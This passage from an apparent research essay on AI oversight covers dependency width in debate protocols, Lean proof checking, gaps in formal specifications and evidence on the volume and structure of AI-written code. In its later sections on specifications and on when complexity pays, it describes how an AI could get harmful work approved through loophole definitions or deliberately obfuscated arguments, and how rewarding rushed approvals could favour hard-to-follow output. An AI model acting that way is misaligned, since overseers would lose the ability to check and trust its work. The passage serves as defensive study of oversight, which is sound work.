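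Debate protocols generally rely on small dependency width without stating it, because they assume that the judge can answer the question at a leaf. If the question at a leaf is whether a component is safe given everything else in the system, the tree can be useless to a human judge even when its depth, branching and sensitivity are low.

### Dependencies in formal mathematics

The best measurements of real dependencies come from mathematics, because proof software records every result that a proof uses. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng et al., 2026) analyses the largest library of mathematics written in Lean. In February 2026 the library contained 308,129 theorems, definitions and other declarations, with 8.4 million dependencies between them. The declarations form only 84 layers. A theorem directly uses a median of 21 earlier declarations, an average of 30.8 and a maximum of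 522. If each theorem counts as one step, the library's dependency width is at least 522.

A mathematician has far less than that to think about. Lean inserts 74.2 per cent of the dependencies automatically, for instance to record what a plus sign means for a particular kind of number. If theorems match this average, only about 8 of their 31 dependencies appear in the source text. A proof also uses its results in separate steps, so a graph with a point for every step would probably be narrower. The study counts the declarations each theorem uses but doesn't calculate the pebbling price.

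The way later work reuses results should help a checker. At least half of all declarations are used directly by no more than one other, so the checker could set most of them aside quickly. It would have to keep a few in view almost permanently, like the lemma that all 100 lines used. The most heavily used declaration, which Lean needs to interpret numerals, supports 89,936 others.

A reviewer who read only a file and its direct imports would miss most of what the file depends on. Only 9.6 per cent of the dependencies are known to stay within one file, and of those that cross between files, 92.2 per cent lead to a file that the first doesn't import directly. But the median file uses only 1.6 per cent of what its imports make available, so much narrower interfaces might be enough.

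### Is AI-produced work wider?

Research on AI-written code doesn't settle this, because most of it examines individual functions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares almost 800,000 human functions with AI versions written from the same descriptions. The AI versions were about half as long and had about half as much branching (conditions and loops). *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) also found that AI code was simpler and more repetitive, but that it contained more high-risk security flaws. Even if a program's functions are short, a judge may have to consider many results together if each function depends on many others.

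*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that code in real projects that was probably AI-written had a similar structure to matched human code, but other files reused it less. Less reuse means fewer recorded dependencies between files, which might suggest a smaller width. It could also mean that an AI has written the same rule in ten places, and a dependency graph doesn't show that those copies have to agree. According to *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), existing studies focus on static measures and short-term quality, and the long-term effects of AI code on maintenance are still poorly understood.

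Several recent studies represent model reasoning as graphs. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) reports that simple linear probes can recover the graph's properties from a model's internal activity. It treats the written reasoning as one of several possible orderings of the same graph. If that is right, a rambling text may express a fairly narrow argument. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tries to predict the quality of reasoning from the graph alone.

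Errors in these graphs would distort any estimate of width. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) requires that an arrow show only an immediate dependency. If a first result supports a second and the second supports the answer, an extra arrow from the first to the answer is usually a mistake. It would also raise the width from 1 to 2, because the judge would still need the first result when checking the answer.

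The method in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) could instead underestimate how many results a judge must consider together. A language model reads each step and chooses which earlier steps that step depends on. The researchers limit the choice to a small pool because a long list takes more computation and makes the model less accurate. They say the pool captures most of the meaningful dependencies, but the ones it misses may include links to much earlier steps, which require a judge to keep track of results for a long time.

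Nobody appears to have compared the dependency width of human and AI-produced work. Lean proofs would be a good place to start, because Li, Peng and colleagues have published their data and methods and offer their figures as a human baseline for AI-written mathematics. Researchers could pair human and AI proofs of the same theorems, record the dependencies between individual steps, and use the same program to search for a narrow checking order for each proof.

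## Proof depth when a machine checks the steps

A judge who receives a proof written in Lean doesn't have to follow the argument, because a program can check every inference. The longest chain of inferences may have a million steps without adding to the judge's work. The judge still has to understand what has been proved, and how much reading that takes depends on the theorem.

### How Lean checks a proof

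Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people or AIs write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Most of its tools help to find and write proofs. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems by fixed rules. Nobody needs to trust the other tools, because a faulty one can waste time but can't get an invalid proof accepted unless the kernel is faulty too.

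The kernel checks each theorem once, and later proofs can use it without rechecking it. The total checking time is therefore roughly the sum of the times for the individual steps, however they are arranged. At an assumed 10,000 steps a second, the million or so steps of Tree A take 105 seconds, and a wide, shallow proof with as many steps takes just as long. Several computers can also split the work of checking a single long chain. Each step states its conclusion, so one computer can check step 900,000 on the assumption that step 899,999 is right while another checks step 899,999. The number of steps can be a poor guide to checking time, though, because a single step may require a long calculation.

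Authors can also leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", or add axioms. A judge should check that a finished proof has no gaps or unexpected axioms, but software can list both.

### Why short proofs have many layers

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut, and they have long known how to rewrite a proof in first-order logic, the standard system, without cuts. *Don't eliminate cut* (Boolos 1984) defends keeping them. *Explosion and Cut Required* (Heck 2022) quotes the central complaint about systems without cuts, that "we are unable to appeal to previously established conclusions".

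A small example shows what lemmas save. Suppose that 0 has some property P, and that whenever a number has P, so does the next number. To prove that 1,048,576 has P without lemmas, one has to apply the second premise 1,048,576 times. Alternatively, one can first apply it 1,024 times to prove a lemma, that if any number has P, so does the number 1,024 higher. Using this lemma 1,024 times completes the proof. More layers shorten the proof further, if each lemma comes from repeated use of the one below it:

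| Layers of lemmas | Times each result is used | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 16 | 80 |
| 9 | 4 | 40 |

Each step in these proofs depends on the one before it, so the lemmas shorten the longest chain of inferences as much as they shorten the text.

More abstract lemmas shorten the proof far more. A number n is "good" if, whenever a number k has P, k + 2^n also has P. By the second premise, 0 is good. If n is good, so is n + 1, because adding 2^n twice adds 2^(n+1). Goodness therefore has the same two features as P, so any proof that m has P using only those features also works as a proof that m is good. Since 0 has P, 2^m then has P too. Repeating the argument gives 2^(2^m), and each further repetition adds another exponential, while the proof grows only moderately.

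The logician Harvey Friedman, in a message that Heck reproduces, applies this to a tower of eight 2s, each the exponent of the one before. A tower of only five 2s already has 19,729 digits. Friedman estimates that the proof would take about ten pages of normal mathematical text with lemmas, and says that without them it would not fit into the solar system. Buss proves in *Sharpened lower bounds for cut elimination* that removing cuts can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials whose height is d minus a constant, where d measures how deeply the statements in the original proof nest terms such as "for all" and "if". The short proof is therefore possible because its lemmas are abstract.

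A richer language can have a similar effect. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2022) formalises a five-premise argument whose shortest proof in first-order logic is astronomically long. In second-order logic, which can also generalise about properties, a proof takes a page or two.

Friedman considers it an open problem to find cases this extreme in familiar mathematics. Still, the small example is enough to show that an overseer shouldn't limit the layers of a machine-checked proof the way one might limit the levels of a claim tree. The limit would make proofs longer without reducing the judge's work.

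### A check whose cost does grow with depth

The kernel has to read the whole proof. When the proof shows that a long computation ran correctly, reading it may take as long as repeating the computation. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) describes a method for a client with a weak computer to check work done by a powerful but untrusted server.

Suppose the computation is a circuit with n input bits, S gates and d levels. The server, or prover, does an amount of work that is polynomial in S. The client, or verifier, does

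(n + d) · polylog(S)

steps, and the two exchange d · polylog(S) bits. Polylog(S) stands for some fixed power of the logarithm of S. The circuit must also have a regular enough structure that the verifier can work out how its gates connect without reading a full description.

Depth matters because the protocol goes through the circuit one level at a time. The prover starts with a claim about the output. In a short exchange, the verifier asks random questions that reduce this to a claim about the level below. If the first claim was false, the new one very likely is too. After d exchanges, the claim is about the input, and the verifier can check it directly.

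For example, suppose a circuit has 1,000 input bits and 2^30 gates, about 1.07 billion. The theorem doesn't specify the power of the logarithm. If the power is 2, the factor is 30², or 900.

| Levels in the circuit | Verifier's steps | Bits exchanged | Compared with running the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 927,000 | 27,000 | about 1,200 times less work |
| 1,000 | 1.8 million | 900,000 | about 600 times less |
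| 100,000 | 91 million | 90 million | about 12 times less |
| 2^30 | 966 billion | 966 billion | 900 times more |

The theorem guarantees only that the verifier catches a false claim at least half the time. Twenty runs reduce the chance of missing it to less than one in a million, but multiply the work by 20. For the circuit with 100,000 levels, checking then takes more work than running the circuit.

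This guarantee depends on the depth d, which appears in the bound, but it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast it with an earlier method by Kilian, in which the prover commits to a long encoded proof and the verifier inspects a few places. That method avoids the factor d, but it is secure only if the prover can't break the cryptography. Adding a second, competing AI can also remove the dependence on depth. In cross-examination, for example, the judge reads 33 bits for a circuit of this size, whatever its shape.

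### What a person still has to read

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but somebody has to decide whether the statement matches what people meant. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give the example of an AI that tries to formalise "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying what kind of numbers these are. Lean treats them as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, and the AI ends up with a valid proof that 3/2 = 1.

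A theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on make up the specification. Yanahama and Sannai wrote a program that lists which parts of the specification a person needs to review. The program includes whatever appears in the statement and leaves out what appears only in the proof, because the kernel has checked the proof. For each definition it includes, it also includes everything that definition uses, directly or indirectly.

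Their counts vary widely. The last two columns below are illustrative and assume that each declaration takes ten minutes to review, and that a reviewer independently misses a fault in 1 per cent of them.

| Theorem | Declarations it depends on | Declarations to review | Time | Chance that no fault gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A version of the prime number theorem | 309 | 1 | 10 minutes | 99% |
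| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 | 50 minutes | 95% |
| That a constructed process is Brownian motion | 227 | 14 | 2.3 hours | 87% |
| A lemma about a digital signature scheme | 45 | 22 | 3.7 hours | 80% |
| Wick's theorem in quantum field theory | 196 | 94 | 16 hours | 39% |
| A technical lemma used for Carleson's theorem | 885 | 105 | 18 hours | 35% |

Carleson's theorem has a very long proof, but its specification is short because mathematicians can state the theorem with concepts already in Lean's standard library. The statement of the technical lemma, a step in the proof, takes far more reading because it uses concepts invented for that proof. A judge who only needs to know that the main theorem is true can ignore the lemma.

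Yanahama and Sannai emphasise the percentage of declarations that their program removes, which averages only 27 per cent for the signature scheme. The number of declarations left matters more to a judge, and it is modest for that scheme. They didn't measure how long people took, and they assume that the definitions in Lean's standard libraries are correct.

The size of the specification is therefore the parameter that has to stay small. Its depth also matters, because a person who reads a definition must understand the definitions beneath it, and the kernel can't do that for them. Like Tree A, a specification is fragile, because one wrong definition can change what the theorem means. The kernel's guarantee doesn't cover this risk. Under Yanahama and Sannai's guarantee, the theorem means what it should if every declaration on the list and the standard library do.

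### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Formal statements have been wrong in many documented cases. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reviews a widely used set of competition problems and finds that some formal versions are easier than the originals. For instance, one may cover only non-negative real numbers when the original problem covers all real numbers. An AI that proves the easier version still gets full credit.

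Sometimes the original wording is at fault. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem was vague, and at first nobody was sure whether Aristotle's proof, though valid, was of the version Erdős had in mind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems stated in Lean, reports that repeated attempts to formalize another Erdős problem, number 978, led mathematicians to refine the original. The project regularly runs AI provers on its statements, partly because the results can expose a faulty one.

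The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a specification says only that a sorting program must return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input. For sorting, this takes one more line, but a hospital's record system could need a very long list of such conditions.

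These mistakes were accidental, but an AI that wanted a harmful program approved could look for a definition that let it pass. A theorem that only authorised users can read a file guarantees little if "authorised" includes everyone who has ever opened the login page. The kernel would still accept the proof, so people, or an AI they have reason to trust, need to write the definitions or check them for such loopholes.

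### When the written proof differs from the formal one

AI developers often publish a readable proof with a formal one. Lean checks only the formal proof, though readers may assume it has checked both. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case in which the two proofs differed. ChatGPT had drafted a proof that relied on a certain function never sending two inputs to the same output. After Aristotle had finished the formal version, the authors noticed that the function didn't have this property. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked.

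In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) deliberately produced the same effect. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the original expression is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors.

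They then examined OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5. A second estimate differs from its Lean counterpart in both bound and method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the paper needs ordinary peer review, which matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse its lemmas. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

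Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. That result rules out a method that works for all texts, but it doesn't mean that a person will struggle with a particular theorem whose specification is five declarations long.

### The 722 manuscripts

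OpenAI has published some results with complete formal proofs and many without. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI released in August 2026, came with a 249-page manuscript. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten results had Lean proofs with no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts for a missing proof.

A much larger release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, and OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main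 results have a Lean proof.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first withdrawals less than 24 hours after publication. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but they include only the problems found straight away. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the formalised share as about 42 per cent. It cited the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some of the proofs without Lean verification contain errors, possibly serious ones.

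Unformalised AI proofs have done much worse elsewhere. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project in which only 13 of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems (6.5 per cent) were "meaningfully correct". The paper presents formal proof as the way to close this gap. Formal checking would exclude the invalid arguments, but it would still pass a valid answer to a misread question.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced solutions to three more problems. Hindustan Times describes one as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little area a thin needle can sweep out as it turns, and another as a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain problems have no fast algorithm. OpenAI released the work on both. If the disproof is right, it removes a standard reason for believing that the clique problem isn't fixed-parameter tractable, though that belief could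 still be true.

It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. At an hour a page, one reader would need about seven months. A Lean proof could spare the committee most of that reading, but someone would still have to check the formal definition of what it means for the theory to exist.

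### The length of AI-written formal proofs

*LeanMarathon* reports the lengths of the formal proofs that its AI system wrote for several Erdős problems. One proof is 3,988 lines of Lean, another is 8,513, and the proofs of a pair of related results total 14,592. Together they contain 258 lemmas and theorems, averaging 105 lines each.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the lengths of such proofs and their written versions. Researchers call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor, and a traditional rule of thumb puts it at about four for formalisations by people. At that rate, the Yang–Mills proof would grow to some 4,600 pages. AI-written proofs could have a very different ratio, especially if the AI repeats an argument instead of stating it once as a lemma.

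The extra length seems a minor obstacle for the AI. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's statement that its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) says that on 18 October the models produced a proof of a 1991 conjecture about waves, and that its formalisation in Lean was complete the next day. But OpenAI chose which results to highlight, and more than half of the October release remained unformalised seven weeks later. The reports don't show whether those proofs were harder to formalise or OpenAI hadn't tried.

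### Work that has no formal specification

Formal proof is an option only if someone can state what would make the work correct. That is possible for much of mathematics and cryptography and for many properties of software. Yanahama and Sannai mention a case in theoretical physics, where formalisation in Lean exposed an error in a widely cited paper. Even there, Lean checks only what follows from the equations, not whether they describe nature accurately or whether an experimenter recorded the data honestly.

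Nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary, a sensible research plan or a contract that serves its owner's interests. Most of the judgements at the leaves of Tree B, such as whether a study was well designed, also lack formal definitions. An AI could write down a definition of "well designed" and prove that a study satisfies it, but the judge would then have to decide whether the definition was good, which may be as hard as judging the study.

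Mathematics also has questions of this kind. Lean can't check whether a theorem is new, important or clearly explained. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the October manuscripts AI slop, and that one specialist couldn't understand the paper on a favourite problem.

Many outputs combine both kinds of question. For example, an AI could prove that the total payable under a contract's payment formula never exceeds £10,000, but whether £10,000 is a reasonable limit depends on the business. Splitting the work this way means the judge doesn't have to check the arithmetic, provided the judge can see which questions the proof leaves open.

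## Why human work keeps these numbers small, and whether AI output does

When work has no formal specification, a judge still depends on its arguments and programs having small structural parameters. These parameters have often been small in work written by people. Michael Fellows and Rod Downey, the founders of parameterized complexity theory, attribute this partly to the limits of human writers. If they are right, the parameters could be different in work written by AI.

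### Work that fits its author

Downey's *Parameterized Complexity for the Skeptic* uses databases as an example. A database may be huge, but the queries are short and logically simple because they are the ones people actually ask. An algorithm that would be hopeless on deeply nested queries can therefore work well in practice.

In the research proposal *Parameterized Complexity for Practical Computing*, Fellows (2017) argues more generally that inputs inherit their parameters from the process that generates them. For example, he suggests that programs have small nesting depth because deeper nesting would "tax the thinking processes and abilities of the programmer". He proposes to study such processes by modelling how typical inputs come about. In one of his examples, a network of routes starts as a single trail, then gains resting places for camels, then side paths made by people gathering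 firewood.

Parameters can be small because of the subject matter as well as human limits. *A Basic Parameterized Complexity Primer* gives the example of computational biology, where the number 4 is typical and DNA's structure is far from random even though nobody wrote it. Fellows says that data on Europe's trains must also have a lot of structure, but that nobody knows what it is. Structure that comes from the subject should remain when the author changes. For example, the number of trials of a drug and how far they agree don't depend on whether a human or an AI reviews the evidence.

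### A compiler that shouldn't work

Fellows's main example is ML, a programming language whose compiler works out whether each expression is a whole number, a list of words, or some other type. Kanellakis and Mitchell (1989) illustrate this with the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. The compiler infers that the function accepts any type and returns a value of the same type. If the compiler can't find a type for an expression, it reports an error before the program runs.

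Type inference for ML is extremely slow in the worst case. *ML Type-Checking is DEXP-complete* (Kfoury, Tiuryn and Urzyczyn, 1989) announced a proof that the problem is complete for exponential time, which rules out any polynomial-time method. *What is the runtime of type inference of OCAML*, a discussion of a descendant of ML, shows how a short program can cause trouble. Its first definition turns a value x into something whose type mentions the type of x twice. The second applies the first twice, so its result mentions that type four times, and the third applies the second twice, which gives 16 mentions. If the pattern continues, the sixth line produces a type with 4.3 billion mentions. A compiler can save space by storing repeated parts once, but the work still roughly doubles with each line.

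ML compilers are nevertheless fast on real programs. According to Fellows, type checking takes time proportional to 2^k · n, where n is the size of the program and k is how deeply its type declarations are nested. Fellows also says that k is typically at most 6 in programs written by people. At a billion steps a second, type checking a program with n = 100,000 and k = 6 takes 6.4 million steps, or about 6 milliseconds. With k = 40, it takes about three and a half years. Making the program ten times as long multiplies the time by ten, while adding ten levels of nesting multiplies it by 1,024.

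Fellows states the limit of 6 without giving measurements, and nesting depth may not be quite the right parameter. Programmers often write long series of definitions that build on one another, and these cause no trouble because most of the definitions don't double the size of a type. It may be more accurate to say that people write programs with small types.

Typical ML programs can be typed quickly, so many programmers wrongly concluded that all ML programs can be. In *Deciding ML typability is complete for deterministic exponential time*, Harry Mairson describes the belief that ML expressions can be typed in polynomial time as "well known but incorrect" folklore.

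### Programs without jumps

Treewidth, which measures how closely a graph resembles a tree, is a second example, with a different explanation. If a graph has small treewidth, removing a few vertices splits it into much smaller parts, and each part can be split the same way, so an algorithm can work on the parts almost separately.

A program's control-flow graph has a vertex for each statement and an edge to each statement that might run next. If the language lets any statement jump to any other, this graph can have large treewidth. Mikkel Thorup proved in *All Structured Programs Have Small Tree Width and Good Register Allocation* (1998) that without such jumps the treewidth is at most 6, however long the program is, even if loops have several exits. The bound holds because ordinary loops and conditions are nested, and each connects to the rest of the program at only a few points. A compiler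 can therefore quickly assign variables to a processor's registers using at most four times the minimum number.

Human limits still matter here, because language designers discouraged jumps partly to make programs easier for people to follow. But once a language has no jumps, the theorem applies to every author, so an AI writing in that language can't exceed the limit, however capable it is. No such limit stops it from writing the six ML definitions, which are legal ML.

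Thorup's theorem covers only the order in which statements can run. It doesn't rule out faults that arise between functions, such as the earlier confusion of pounds and pence.

### Whose limits matter

The argument from limited authors implies that work will fit the limits of whoever writes it. When people write for other people, the author and the judge have roughly the same limits, but an AI's work could be within its own limits and far beyond the judge's. Halford's experiments suggest that people can relate about four variables at once. If an AI could relate 12, it could easily write an argument with 12 interacting variables. A checking method that takes 2^k steps for k variables would need 256 times as many steps for that argument as for one with four.

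There are good reasons to expect AI work to stay simple anyway. Language models learn from human text and code, so they reproduce human habits such as writing short functions and dividing arguments into sections. An agent that can't fit a whole codebase into its context also works better if each part makes sense separately, and a developer who runs dozens of agents at once needs tasks that don't interfere with one another. The OpenAI team that enforced a layered structure on its code did so mainly to help later agents. Much of the training for coding models also relies on tests and reviews, which may favour modular work.

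The argument from habit seems strongest for models that mostly imitate people, and weaker the more developers train them on results. Context limits also restrict how complex a structure models can work with, but these limits are far above what a human judge can handle and may rise with each generation of models. Tests do little to keep structure simple, because a tidy program and a tangled one that behave identically pass the same tests.

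Reviewers can object to tangled code, but many now comment on a smaller share of changes. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most changes made by a person working with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two thirds of these changes came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and such changes were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members.

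Optimisation doesn't produce simplicity unless the score rewards it. In OpenAI's legibility experiments, described earlier, a model trained only to get school arithmetic problems right began writing solutions that were hard to read.

### More work and harder work

An overseer may need more time because an AI produces more work or because each piece has a larger parameter. The table compares the two effects under the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues. It again assumes a 99 per cent chance of catching a lie and one minute of the judge's time per run.

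| What the AI submits | Leaves | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|
| One argument like Tree B | 970,299 | 5 hours |
| Ten separate arguments like Tree B | 9.7 million | 49 hours |
| One like Tree B, with a fourth level | 96 million | 20 hours |
| One like Tree B, with 55 of 99 in support instead of 66 | 970,299 | 59 hours |
| One like Tree B, with 50 of 99 in support | 970,299 | 4.8 years |

Ten times as much work of the same form takes ten times as much effort to check. An organisation can plan for that by hiring more judges, checking a sample or accepting less output. A larger parameter is harder to plan for. The last two arguments have the same number of leaves as the first, so an overseer who counted claims or lines would expect all three to take five hours.

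The judge's time grows exponentially with the number of levels, but not with the size of the argument, since the fourth level multiplies the leaves by 99 and the judge's time by only 4. Five levels beyond the fourth would bring the judge's time to about ten years.

### Pull requests at one company

The most detailed record of how the volume of work changes comes from He and colleagues, who analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI, and the average active developer produced 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

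The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points, so developers weren't reaching their target by splitting work into smaller pieces. If review effort is proportional to length and the median is a fair guide to the average, the 3.1-fold rise in pull requests meant about 5.4 times as much review work, or 3.6 times as much per reviewer.

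The number of files per pull request didn't change, and neither did the number of commits (the separate steps in which developers save their work). If AI-written changes spanned more parts of the program at once, the number of files would probably have risen, so volume seems to have grown without a change in structure. But a change to one file can depend on a dozen others that it leaves untouched, and a count of changed files doesn't include those.

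The company's whole codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines, and from about 500 repositories to more than 1,000. This growth could add structure as well as volume. If any repository could affect any other, doubling their number would roughly quadruple the pairs to check. Most repositories presumably have little to do with one another, but the study doesn't measure how many are connected.

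Adopting AI tools raised developers' output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the rise was 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. The study doesn't establish whether newer repositories gained more because of their age or because they use more modern technology. AI may help most where the code is already easy to divide. If so, the company's averages are weak evidence about the changes AI makes to its most tangled code.

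### Half a million lines in eleven days

A larger burst of output came from the rewrite of Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, adding over a million lines. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 20 months of full-time work to read a million. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, but there is outside evidence that the Rust version is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

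Sumner deliberately kept the program's architecture the same. Each of the 1,448 Zig files became a Rust file, with as few changes in behaviour as possible. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each file, and an existing test suite with about a million assertions checked the whole program. The port therefore shows that checking can keep up with a very large volume of work when people have already divided it into parts and written the tests, but it doesn't show how Claude would have divided the program itself.

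Even so, some of the work required information from outside the file being translated. Before the translation, agents traced how each piece of data was used across the program and recorded in a shared table how long it had to stay in memory. Without that table, an agent translating one file would have had to look through many others. A reviewer caught one mistake in which the new code released memory that a library was still going to use. The code compiled and looked plausible, and the reviewer had to know how the library behaved to see the problem.

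Rust also imposed some structure. It doesn't let separately compiled packages depend on one another in a circle, and like the ban on jumps, this rule applies whether the author is a person or an AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full version had about 1,600 compiler errors, and that fixing them included dealing with circular dependencies.

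### What comparisons of code can tell

The studies of AI-written code described earlier don't show larger parameters either, at least within single functions. There, AI code tended to be simpler but more repetitive than human code.

Repetition adds volume at first. It can add structure later, because when a repeated rule changes, someone has to find every copy and make sure they still agree.

Evidence on what happens later to AI-written code is mixed. He et al. cite work showing that developers rewrite agent-written code more often and that AI tools add technical debt (shortcuts that make future changes harder). They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble building on code written with AI than on other code. More rewriting could mean that the code is tangled, or just that rewriting has become easier.

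The data show a large growth in volume and no clear growth in structure. The evidence for growth in volume is much firmer because it rests on direct counts. The evidence on structure comes mostly from single functions and changes, where dependency width is hardest to see. These studies also don't measure the sensitivity of the arguments AIs make in words.

### When complexity pays

All these measurements are of work by people who had little to gain from making it hard to check. Suppose an overseer has examined 10,000 of an AI's outputs and none had a dependency width above 4. If future outputs come from the same process, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 will exceed that width. The calculation no longer applies if the AI starts to benefit from exceeding a width of 4, because the outputs then come from a different process.

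ML shows that a record of this kind loses its value once someone wants to produce a hard case. Decades of fast compilation are good evidence that the next ordinary program will compile quickly, but they are no evidence about a program meant to stall the compiler, since its author can copy the six definitions from a web page. Downey's remark about databases has the same limitation, because queries are simple when they come from people who want an answer, and an attacker may want the database to stop responding. An AI trying to get a false claim accepted has a similar reason to look for an obfuscated argument, however rare such arguments have been.

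The AI doesn't need to intend this. If tired reviewers approve changes they can't follow, and developers reward a model for each approval, training may favour changes that are hard to follow. He and colleagues' study doesn't report that the company trained models on its approvals, but a developer who did so with reviewers under similar pressure would take this risk.

A limit that a compiler enforces is much safer than one that authors happen to have respected, but an author can obey an enforced limit and move the complexity somewhere else. Any program full of jumps can be rewritten as a single loop with a variable that holds the number of the next step. Each pass runs that step and then updates the number. The new program has no jumps, so Thorup's limit holds. To understand the program, a reader still has to work out every route between the steps, and those routes now depend on the variable's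 values, which the control-flow graph doesn't show. Software companies use this technique to make their programs harder to reverse-engineer.
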